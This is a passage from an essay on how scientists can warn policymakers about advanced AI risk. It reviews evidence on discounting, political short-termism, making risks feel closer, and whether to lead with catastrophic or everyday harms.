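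The United States, by contrast, has returned to higher discount rates. Its main guidance on analysing regulations, Circular A-4, dates from 2003 and tells agencies to use both 3% and 7%. According to the think tank American Action Forum, the lower rate reflects how society trades present for future consumption, and the higher rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in 2023. President Trump then restored the 2003 version by executive order, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Cordes (2026), an economist who had reviewed the 2023 draft, dates the reversal to January 2025.

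*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by the White House budget director (Vought, 2025), did much the same for the guidance on federal programmes, bringing back a 1992 text whose standard rate is 7%. A search for American discount rates may also turn up figures between 3.4% and 4.1% for 2026 from the White House budget office (OMB, 2026). These are forecasts of interest rates, not adjusted for inflation, for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building.

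So an American agency that follows the rules will report two values for a loss 40 years away, one more than four times the other, whether or not the loss involves AI.

### Why the official rate explains little about AI

The scientist's note to the technology minister warned of a loss of control within five years. At 7%, the highest official discount rate in either country, a harm five years away keeps 71% of its weight. At Britain's 3%, it keeps 86%. For delay alone to cut the weight to a tenth, the minister would have to discount at about 58% a year, which no finance ministry does. An adviser could reduce it just as much by persuading her that the chance of disaster is 1% rather than 10%.

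The British reform shows that the discount rate matters little when a loss is only a few years away. At a constant rate, going from 3.5% to 3% raises the present value of avoiding a $1,000 billion loss 40 years away from about $253 billion to $307 billion. If the loss is three years away, the value rises only from $902 billion to $915 billion. The half point therefore matters to campaigners for flood defences or forests, but it makes little difference to the case of someone warning about a danger they think is close.

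Permanent losses are an exception. Extinction in five years' time would take away every later year as well, and the discount rate decides how much those later years count. Suppose a country's output would otherwise stay at today's level for ever. Losing all of it from year five onwards then has a present value of about 45 years' output at 2%, but only about 10 years' output at 7%. An official using the higher rate would value the future at less than a quarter as much. Even so, ten years of a nation's entire output is a colossal loss, so a high discount rate cannot by itself make extinction look unimportant. (Output is also a poor measure of what people would lose.)

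A more practical reason not to blame the official rate is that it only enters a decision when officials write a formal appraisal. The rate comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, last updated October 2026), a British manual that officials must use for proposals involving significant public spending and should also use for regulations. The manual does not decide policy or set objectives. If a minister thanks the sender of a warning without asking for an appraisal, nobody applies the rate.

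The standard discount rate may be the wrong tool for evaluating a decision to slow the development of advanced AI. Freeman and Groom recommend a separate, detailed analysis for "transformational" projects, partly because these may change the economy's growth rate. Slowing AI development could well do that.

### Present bias

The official method treats every year of delay alike, but people often give extra weight to whatever happens right now. Economists call this present bias, and often model it by multiplying everything in the future by one further number, *β* (beta), which is less than 1.

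If *β* is 0.7 (an invented but not outlandish value) and the discount rate is 3%, delaying a benefit from today to next year cuts its weight from 1 to 0.68, while delaying it from year five to year six lowers its weight by less than 0.02.

This can lead a minister to keep planning to act next year. Suppose a testing programme would cost £80 million next year and save £100 million the year after. Today both sums lie in the future, so *β* shrinks them equally and the programme looks worthwhile to her. A year later the cost is immediate, so she counts it at the full £80 million but the saving at only £68 million, and she puts the programme off again.

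Present bias could therefore explain some neglect of near harms where the official rate cannot, but it is far too weak to cut a harm to a tenth of its weight. Much of the evidence for it also comes from people's choices about their own money and effort, whereas a minister spends other people's. A warner who suspects present bias would naturally ask for a binding decision today about a cost that begins next year.

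### Whether voters punish foresight

A politician who isn't impatient herself might still act impatiently because she expects voters to. Brookings' *Can Congress Legislate for the Future?* gives the usual version of this argument. Members of Congress want to get credit and avoid blame, but a long-term reform brings political trouble immediately, while its effects may not appear for decades.

The best-known evidence about voters comes from American disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared government spending with election results by county, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparing for disasters. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. Someone who wants a government to prevent an AI catastrophe faces a similar problem. But we can't tell from the voting figures what the voters were thinking.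 They may have cared about preparation but not noticed it, because a reinforced levee is less visible to them than a relief cheque in the post.

Experiments can separate these explanations better, and they make voters look less short-sighted. In an experiment reported in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) told some Americans that without reform Social Security would run short of money in five years, and others that it would run short in 40. In both cases the remedy was modestly higher taxes and lower benefits now. Support for it was nearly 20 percent higher when the crisis was five years off.

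Doubt about the promise explained the gap more than impatience did. Telling some participants that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" and easy to carry out noticeably narrowed the gap. Whether the benefits came soon or late mattered mainly to people who had little trust in government.

A Finnish study found partly similar results. In February 2019, about 830 Finns each made seven choices between pairs of hypothetical policies, which varied at random in timing, cost, certainty and other features. Policies whose benefits would take 5 to 10 years were as popular as those with benefits within two years. A wait of 20 to 30 years made a policy about 4 percentage points less likely to be chosen, whereas a large tax rise made it about 19 points less likely.

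The Finnish results did not confirm the role of trust, since delay mattered about equally to people who trusted politicians and people who didn't. But the test was weak because fewer than 90 participants had high trust. The two experiments suggest that voters will usually accept a wait as long as AI warnings now involve, provided they believe the policy will work and the cost is not too high. Neither experiment tested whether voters would pay to prevent a disaster they would never see happen.

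### Whether elections make politicians short-sighted

There is less direct evidence about politicians, but there are some good studies of local ones. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) surveyed more than 1,500 elected municipal politicians in Canada between 2020 and 2022. They asked each to imagine a busy bridge in very poor repair. Plan A was emergency repairs that would keep the bridge going for ten years. Plan B was a new bridge that would last at least 60 years but take five years to build, with traffic diverted in the meantime.

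A majority chose the new bridge in all three years. In 2021 and 2022 the researchers described the disruption much more vividly, with a long detour, serious congestion and "considerable frustration for residents", and support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. Support fell by about the same amount among politicians who had seen both versions, so the fall did not come from a change in who took part. But it may slightly exaggerate the effect of early disruption, because the newer wording also made Plan A more attractive by cutting the repairs from four months to ten weeks.

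The time left until the next election made no detectable difference. The new bridge would always open after polling day, so a politician worried about re-election had a reason to prefer the repair, and a stronger one as the vote approached. An earlier experiment on politicians, cited in the paper, found only a small effect. The researchers are cautious about their result because Canadian councillors usually win re-election, and because an election may begin to matter only in its last weeks, which a measure in years would miss.

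Politicians' beliefs about voters mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 10, 48% placed voters nearer the short-term end and 35% nearer the long-term end. Those who thought voters looked only to the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge. They also seemed to react more strongly to the extra disruption. This is a correlation, and a politician who likes building bridges may assume that voters like them too. But it suggests that two ministers with the same election date can feel very different electoral pressure.

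Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, surveyed Swedish councillors and got 3,925 replies. They used a list experiment because they suspected that politicians would not admit to electoral motives. Councillors saw a list of circumstances that might put them off building a cycle path and said how many would do so, but not which. Half of them saw one extra circumstance, that work would not start until after the next election. Comparing the two groups' average counts showed that about 17% of councillors in governing parties were more reluctant for that reason. The effect was more than three times as large among those whose chances of re-election were about even as among those who felt certain of it.

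So elections do make some politicians more short-sighted. But most of the same councillors thought that a close election would encourage investment, and the accounts of Swedish municipalities show that investment did rise when the governing parties' hold on office became less secure.

I would hesitate to apply that comforting result to AI. The theory that elections discourage investment, which Cronert and Nyman trace to the economist Kenneth Rogoff, assumes that voters see nothing until after they have voted. Voters can see a cycle path as soon as the digging starts, whereas a laboratory that tests AI systems is much closer to what Rogoff assumed.

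National politicians may also differ from councillors, though probably not by reasoning more carefully. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as other people to several common decision errors. They were more likely to stick with whatever the researchers presented as the existing policy, and to keep investing in a failing course after putting money into it. They also discounted the future differently from other people. Their attachment to existing policy is probably a bigger obstacle to people warning about AI than their discounting, because most remedies for AI risk are new.

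Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, reviewed the wider research and found that short-termism depends on many conditions besides elections, including the state of the economy, whether parties share power and whether losers get compensation. An upcoming election alone is therefore a poor explanation of a minister's inaction.

### Designing a remedy that survives the delay

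Most of these findings concern the proposal attached to a warning, and the warner can often change that proposal. For example, the scientist's proposal for testing before release could take several forms.

A simple version has an advantage if the reassurance in the pension experiment works on ministers as it did on citizens. "No developer may release a system above this size until the institute has tested it" is easy to grasp and check. A scheme with five tiers of risk and a points system may be cleverer, but the minister can imagine more ways for it to go wrong. The simplicity has to be real, since her officials will soon find any complication the note left out.

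She will also want to know whether the next government would undo her work. Cronert and Nyman asked governing councillors what mattered in decisions about major investments. The councillors most often called wide support in the council and a low risk that a new government would cancel the project important, ahead of noticeable gains before the election. Jacobs and Matthews found a similar concern among American citizens, who were more willing to pay higher taxes for long-term investments if the law reserved the money for that purpose.

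This suggests that the AI institute should find a sponsor in the opposition before going to the minister, and pay for the tests with a fee that the law reserves for testing. But a law that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct, which is a problem because AI changes quickly. Parliament could set the duty and the budget in law and leave the content of the tests to the institute.

The form an early cost takes can matter as much as its size. Cronert and Nyman asked councillors about a cleaner power plant whose benefits would exceed its cost. Some read that it would require a temporary tax rise or spending cut, and others that it would mean postponing possible tax cuts and spending increases. The second group was about half a step more supportive on a five-step scale (*d* = 0.4), and the first leaned slightly against the plant. Municipalities also invested 7% to 17% more in years after a budget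 surplus, depending on the method, although other things that encourage investment may accompany a surplus.

Someone warning about advanced AI could therefore ask for a share of next year's increase in the science budget before any minister has promised it to someone else. Taking the same sum from an existing programme would give the people who run it a reason to oppose the request. A fee on developers would avoid that conflict, but the developers may oppose it.

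The list experiment also suggests giving the minister something to show voters before her next election. The institute could publish its first test results within a year, even if the full regime takes three.

Finally, the warner should find out what the minister believes about her voters, perhaps by asking whether they would thank her for the measure in five years. If she thinks they would, more polling will add little. If she thinks they care only about this year, a survey of her own voters may help, particularly if it names the measure and states its cost. A general poll showing that people worry about AI would not resolve her doubt, since people can worry about something and still resent paying for it. The Canadian survey did not include any attempt to change politicians' beliefs about voters, so it remains a guess that better evidence would change their decisions.

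## Deciding whether to make the risk feel closer

Official appraisals give a danger five years away most of the weight they would give an immediate one, but it can still feel remote to the minister who reads about it. To make the danger feel real enough to act on, people who advise on warnings often suggest giving an early date, naming a place the minister knows and describing someone like her. Most tests of this advice concern climate change, because climate campaigners have heard it for years, and the results are discouraging on the whole.

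### The theory behind the advice

The advice draws on construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in the 1990s. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that feel far off in time or place, unlikely, or removed from themselves. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about the couple's love for each other, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

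On this theory, a minister who expects a loss of control over AI in the 2040s would think about it in general terms, as a question about humanity's future, but would think about practical details, such as which official to phone, if they expected it in the spring.

The second step in the advice is that people who think concretely are more likely to act. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* describes this chain from closeness to concrete thought to engagement, but calls the evidence mixed. Many researchers still accept that closeness promotes engagement. *Cognition in Climate Change*, a review from October 2025, treats distance as one of the main barriers to climate action.

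The advice to make the risk feel closer needs to be tested separately from the theory behind it. Closeness might move people through fear or self-interest even if it had no effect on how abstractly they think, in which case the advice would work even though the theory was wrong.

### Whether distance makes people think abstractly

In Liberman and Trope's first experiment, in 1998, 32 participants read a list of everyday activities and chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". People who imagined doing these things next year chose the abstract description more often than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was large (*d* = 0.92), but with so few participants the data were consistent with a true effect anywhere from 0.18 to 1.66.

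Calderon and colleagues repeated the test with 78 laboratories and 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, and published the final version of their paper in 2026. Each person took part in one of four experiments. One repeated the 1998 study, and another repeated a 2006 study in which New York students imagined moving to a flat 3 or 3,000 miles away. The team found no suitable study to repeat for the other two kinds of distance, so it adapted the same method to them.

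| Kind of distance | Near version | Far version | Original effect (*d*) | New effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | A new flat just outside one's own city | A new flat near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Other people | Someone of similar age, background and interests | Someone very different | – | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of needing help to move house | The friend has a 5% chance | – | 0.03 |

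A positive number means that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts. Only the result for time was both positive and distinguishable from zero, and it was only barely distinguishable. On average, thinking about next year instead of tomorrow changed about a third of one answer out of 19.

The negative result came from a flaw in the questionnaire. Most of the abstract descriptions sound nicer than the concrete ones, and participants chose nicer descriptions for a person who resembled them. Once the team allowed for this, the effect disappeared (*d* = 0.006).

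Participants probably did notice the distances, so that is unlikely to explain these results. Their ratings of how near or far each version felt differed greatly (*d* between 0.98 and 1.98). The questionnaire can also detect abstract thinking, because scores change a lot when researchers simply tell people to think abstractly. The older studies seem to be weaker evidence, since half of them had 70 participants or fewer, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.08 requires almost 5,000.

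A second project repeated a wider range of studies. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, describes repeating 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2.

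Defenders of the theory have replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They blame the big replication's results on how the laboratories ran it, citing inattentive participants, people answering in a non-native language, translations that lost the original meaning, and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. Their reanalysis of some of the data and a new study both showed an effect of time.

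The defenders' complaint about the ratings of near and far is stronger than their complaints about comprehension and translation, because the people who gave those ratings had taken part in a different experiment. About 17% of the participants, a large share, could not correctly say what the instructions had asked them to imagine, but removing them left the effect of time at 0.08. If poor translations had hidden a real effect, the results should have differed between languages, and the team found no sign that they did. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises doubts about design and measurement, and argues for revising the theory rather than judging it a success or a failure.

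Time may have a small effect that careful experimenters can bring out with attentive native speakers. That would interest psychologists, but it would be of little use to a scientist whose note a minister reads in a hurry between meetings.

### Whether closeness makes people act

Climate studies test more directly whether making a risk feel closer leads people to act. In the most thorough review, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) found that most people already think climate change is happening now and close by, that people who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and that making it feel closer does not reliably lead to more action. They worry that the opposite seems so obvious that governments will design useless campaigns based on it.

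Their first finding may not apply to AI. Most of the local American officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 did not expect to make decisions about AI within a few years, so there may have been more room to make the risk feel closer.

Even in theory, making a risk feel closer does not clearly lead to more action. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger et al., 2016) argues that closeness should change what people base a decision on, without necessarily changing the decision. In two experiments, people thinking of climate change as distant relied more on how sceptical they were, while those thinking of it as close relied more on how afraid they were. The second pattern appeared only for fear that participants reported, not when the researchers tried to induce it, so fear may not have been the cause. If ministers respond similarly, making a danger feel closer would have more influence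 on those who are already frightened and rather little on those who are not.

By far the largest test compared 11 messages in 63 countries. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of the messages or to a control group that read a passage of literature. The message that made climate change feel closer raised belief the most, but by only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Support for climate policies rose the most, by 2.6 points, when people wrote a letter about what they were doing now, for a child close to them to read in the future. Both averages were already high, at about 86 for belief and 72 for policy support.

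The effects also depended on what people already believed. The closeness message persuaded some doubters that climate change was real, but it hardly changed doubters' support for policies. The letter raised policy support among almost everyone, including most doubters.

In the study's one test of effort, participants could work through up to eight dull pages of numbers, and each finished page paid for a real tree. People who had received the closeness message or written the letter finished fewer pages than the control group. The simplest explanation is that both exercises took a long time and used up people's patience, although some of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

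Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues avoided the problem of time in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025). They gave part of the same sample, in six countries, a series of choices between resting for ten seconds, which earned a little money for charity, and clicking a set number of boxes in that time, which earned more. The number ranged from 50% to 95% of each person's maximum. Participants who had received the closeness message worked harder for a climate charity, relative to a charity that fed the hungry. This is the best evidence that closeness can change behaviour. But the researchers excluded nearly half of those who reached the task, mostly for missing too many rounds, so the remaining 3,055 were probably more diligent than most people.

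Making a risk feel closer may also help a message get noticed. Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, worked with an Australian bank that was emailing 12,985 customers in areas prone to wildfire. Half of the emails named the customer's suburb. Of the customers who received those emails, 0.96% (62 people) clicked for advice on protecting their homes, compared with 0.48% (31 people) of the others.

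These homeowners had their own houses to protect, so the result may not carry over to policymakers. A familiar place name can also attract attention without making a fire feel any closer. Even so, the result is encouraging for a scientist whose main problem is getting a minister to read a note. If the note can truthfully mention the minister's own region, it probably should, though the scientist should not expect the place name to persuade her of anything beyond reading it.

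### What happened when researchers changed the date for AI

Forecasts about AI differ by decades, so researchers can vary the date in an experiment and keep it plausible. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this in the study that UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three accounts of experts who expected AI to replace workers, from software engineers to nurses. Each account gave a different year, either 2026, 2030 or 2060.

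Taken together, the three accounts made people more concerned about technological unemployment. But the earlier dates did not generally make them more concerned than the later one. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), which describes the survey in more detail, only the 2060 account significantly raised worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. (The same article also states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which does not fit the paper's own abstract.)

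The experiment does not show that a later date is more frightening. Only one group's rise in worry was statistically significant, but that does not show that the groups differed from one another. With about 600 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for the early dates, but it is fairly good evidence against a large one.

The guess about credibility is plausible, since the survey took place in March 2024, when the earliest date, 2026, was less than three years away. It also points to a general difficulty with making a risk feel closer, because construal level theory treats likelihood as a kind of distance. An account that moves mass unemployment from 2060 to 2026 brings it nearer in time, but readers who don't believe the 2026 date will see it as less likely, and therefore more distant in that sense.

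None of the dates changed people's views on limiting automation, paying for retraining or introducing a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Zhang found much the same before chatbots were common. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports three earlier experiments in which making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

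This evidence all concerns jobs, and a warning about losing control of AI might have a different effect. Public attention to AI has also grown a great deal since March 2024. But people could easily connect the threat in these experiments to their own lives, and the remedies were familiar. If an early date did not raise support for retraining, it seems unlikely to raise support for a testing regime that most people have never heard of.

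### Stories set in the reader's own future

Giving a date is a minimal way to make a risk feel close. Two studies from 2026 tried a much richer one, using AI to produce stories about a participant's own life or family.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes a story with the participant. It asks about the person's circumstances, opens the story with a plausible event and suggests short continuations, which the person can accept or ignore. In the first experiment, with 1,007 participants, one group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after the government cut training grants. Another group read an existing story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third group used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, had the same design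 but was about a cyberattack on satellites.

The table gives the effect of writing the personal story in standard deviations.

| Subject | Compared with | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Reading a story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

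The stories made both subjects feel closer by almost exactly the same amount, yet attitudes changed several times as much for satellites as for science funding. So closeness alone cannot explain the change in attitudes. The researchers had expected a bigger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also measured attitudes with two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second, which could account for part of the gap.

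Participants' prior knowledge also seems to have mattered. In the science funding experiment, the stories changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject and had almost no effect on the rest. Satellite security is probably like AI risk a few years ago, when few people had a view on it. As of late 2026, AI risk has become a partisan issue in the United States, and senior politicians have taken public positions on it. A personal story therefore seems more likely to influence a newly appointed minister than someone who has chaired a technology committee for years.

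In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had 1,654 American parents read about two possible climates in 2050, one after strong climate policies and one without them. Some parents read a plain report. Others read the same material as a letter from a stranger in 2050 or from their own child, with the child's name and home town included.

Both letters made parents feel more empathy for future generations, but neither made them more willing to support climate policies than the plain report did. Nor did either letter clearly increase the number who donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letter from their own child did no better than the letter from a stranger. The letters also made the good outcomes seem less likely, which is a concern for anyone trying to convince a policymaker that a remedy can work.

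The researchers analysed only the parents who had opened both scenarios, and more people dropped out of the letter groups than out of the report group, which makes the comparison less reliable. But the parents who stayed with the letters were probably more interested, which would tend to make the letters look better than they were.

The 63-country study, in which a letter raised policy support, differed from this one in two ways that may explain the conflicting results. People in that study wrote the letter themselves, and writing down what one is doing for a child may work like a promise. The comparison groups also differed. Vlasceanu and colleagues compared their letter with a passage of literature, while Powdthavee and colleagues compared theirs with a factual report on the same subject. The report may have influenced parents too, with the letters adding nothing to its effect. The comparison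 with a factual report is more useful to a scientist deciding what to send a minister, because a report is probably what the scientist would send instead of a letter.

None of these studies included ministers, but experiments tend to give similar results for elites and the public. The best first guess is therefore that a minister who feels closer to a danger will pay it a little more attention and perhaps believe in it a little more, without becoming much keener on a particular law. It makes sense to find out first whether she thinks the danger is remote. If she already expects trouble within her own term but doubts that her institute could do anything about it, making the danger feel closer would not address her doubt.

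### When to state a near date

Giving an early date for the risk does little to win support, so there is no good reason to choose one for its emotional effect. In Jacobs and Matthews's pension experiment, support was higher when the crisis was nearer, but impatience was not the main reason.

An earlier date can make a warning count for less. Suppose a minister discounts the future at 3% a year and thinks there is a 10% chance of a disaster ten years from now. If the warning instead puts the disaster five years away, its weight after discounting rises from 0.74 to 0.86. A fall in her estimate of the chance from 10% to 8.6% would cancel that gain. Her estimate should fall at least a little, because a disaster within five years can't be more likely than a disaster within ten.

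A date is useful mainly because it tells the policymaker when she has to start. Suppose a testing law would take two years to pass and the institute would then need a year to hire and train its staff. If the scientist believes dangerous systems could arrive within five years, the minister has to begin almost at once. If they will not arrive before 2060, she can reasonably leave the matter to a successor. So if the date affects the timetable, the scientist should state it, even if it sounds alarming. It would be a serious mistake to treat Menon and Zhang's result as a reason to say 2060 because people find that date easier to believe, since a minister who accepted it would sensibly do nothing for years.

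Nobody seems to have directly measured how much credibility a warner loses when a predicted date passes without the event, but we can estimate roughly how much a fair-minded minister should lower her confidence. Suppose she thinks a scientist is equally likely to know the field or to be guessing. The scientist tells her flatly that AI systems will be doing most AI research by the end of 2028. She expects such a prediction to come true 80% of the time if the scientist knows the field and 20% of the time if the scientist is guessing. If it hasn't come true by the end of 2028, her confidence that the scientist knows the field should fall from 50% to 20%.

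Now suppose the scientist had told her that there was a one in three chance of it happening by then. Even an expert who gave those odds would see nothing happen two times out of three, so if nothing happens, her confidence in the scientist should fall only to about 45%. If the event does happen, her confidence should rise to about 63%, instead of the 80% it would reach after a flat prediction. A flat prediction puts the scientist's reputation at risk, and if it fails, other people who give similar warnings will lose credibility too.

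These figures are invented, and a real minister may forget the odds and remember only the year. Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists included a date, and people still bring it up ten years later. Anyone who told a minister in 2024 that AI would replace nurses and teachers by 2026 would now have to explain why that hadn't happened, however carefully they had qualified the forecast.

The scientist should attach the date to a capability and describe the danger as something that could follow from it. The claim that "AI systems may be doing most AI research by 2031" can be true even if no disaster follows. "We may lose control by 2031" sounds much the same to a busy reader, but it will look foolish in 2032 if the systems arrived on time and the precautions worked.

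The note could then read: "AI systems could be doing most AI research by 2031, though it may take longer. A testing law would take about three years to put into effect, so we would need to start in this session of parliament to be ready." If AI systems aren't doing most AI research by 2031, the minister will have a testing regime earlier than she needed it, and the scientist can point out that the note said it might take longer.

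## Choosing which harms to put first

A warning about advanced AI can open with catastrophic risk, with everyday harms, or with an everyday harm that leads on to the catastrophe. The scientist's note to the technology minister could start with AI escaping its makers' control, with lost jobs, or with a chatbot that harmed a child. The public tends to find everyday harms more compelling than catastrophic risk, but nobody seems to have shown that opening with them produces laws that reduce the risk of catastrophe. A note that asks for a particular law should probably open with a harm the law would reduce.

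### The test that jobs won

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for putting everyday harms first. They work for organisations that campaign on AI and wanted to know which messages would mobilise the public behind regulation. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction.

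Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. According to the paper's abstract, extinction ranked last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers used best-worst scaling. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. To see how the scoring works, suppose ten people see the same four messages and choose as follows.

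| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 6 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Children | 3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Weapons | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 7 | −0.6 |

In the simplest version, a message's score is the number of people who picked it as best, minus the number who picked it as worst, divided by the number who saw it. Forcing a choice is useful because people who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. But the scores add up to zero, so they show only how the messages compare. The scores could be the same whether everyone would sign a petition after reading any of the messages or no one would.

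The test had no control group either, so it cannot show whether any message changed anyone's view of a policy. People may pick a message about jobs because they already agree with it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and often thought they were responsible for retraining. That fits Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which accounts of AI replacing workers raised worry without changing support for any policy. Children may be a better theme for a campaign, since all three messages about them did about equally well.

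Weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of inequality and mental health, so the themes don't divide neatly into everyday and catastrophic harms. Extinction may have done badly because it is hard to picture, rather than because people stop paying attention when a harm is very large. With only three messages per theme, one poor message can also drag down an average. Mental health would have scored about zero, instead of well below, without a message about an AI therapist causing someone to doubt what was real.

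### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages.

People avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and cling to the beliefs they already hold. A reader who learns that AI could kill everyone may therefore look for a reason to dismiss the idea.

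People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every seven months. After three and a half years, they could do 64-hour tasks. Someone who expected a steady gain of one hour every seven months would predict seven-hour tasks and find a scenario based on doubling far-fetched.

Finally, people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine their child becoming attached to a chatbot, but an AI takeover is harder to relate to because nobody has experienced one.

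Psychologists have tested all three ideas in other settings, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. Their test ranked messages but could not show why some did better. The explanation about death fits the results rather poorly, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death. Participants in the focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide and whose deaths news reports had linked to chatbots. The explanation about personal relevance fits better, although making climate change feel closer has not reliably led people to act.

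The paper also uses Google searches as a sign of public interest. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news coverage of Raine's death set off a wave of searches about AI and suicide. Earlier events, including the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, had produced nothing similar. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers warn that search figures are volatile and may not predict lasting action. It also predates the surge of public attention in September 2026, which followed a warning about extinction, so such warnings can attract attention when somebody gives up a job to make them.

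### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Other critics share Kayser-Bril's view that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* examines. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American*. If these critics are right, a scientist who opens with loss of control could make a minister care less about discrimination or misinformation.

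Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they randomly assigned participants to read either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions. The headlines were about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI.

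People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing such disasters, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms. Their ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, but did not fall in the larger third experiment. The drop in the second experiment just missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if all were false.

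Participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Their doubt about catastrophe seems to be mostly about its likelihood, so describing the end of humanity at greater length probably won't reduce that doubt.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, arguing that worries about AI generally reinforce one another. That seems plausible for the public, who can worry about several things at once. But a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill this year has to choose, and we cannot infer from an experiment with headlines which harms it would drop.

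### What a frightening article changes

An experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation compared messages about catastrophe with no message, which the best-worst test could not do. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

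The frightening article did the most to raise people's sense of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Among its readers, 9% gave extinction the highest possible risk rating, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to be significant. The hopeful article increased support slightly more than the others, apparently because its readers were more likely to think regulation would work. So even the least popular of several messages can increase support for regulation somewhat.

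The study's author points out its weaknesses. It tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and it used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may explain the results. Its analysis of why the articles worked also relies partly on correlations. Even so, its practical implication is easy to follow. A scientist who describes a catastrophe should also describe a measure that could prevent it, particularly to a minister who already doubts the remedy.

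### When everyday harms make catastrophe seem less real

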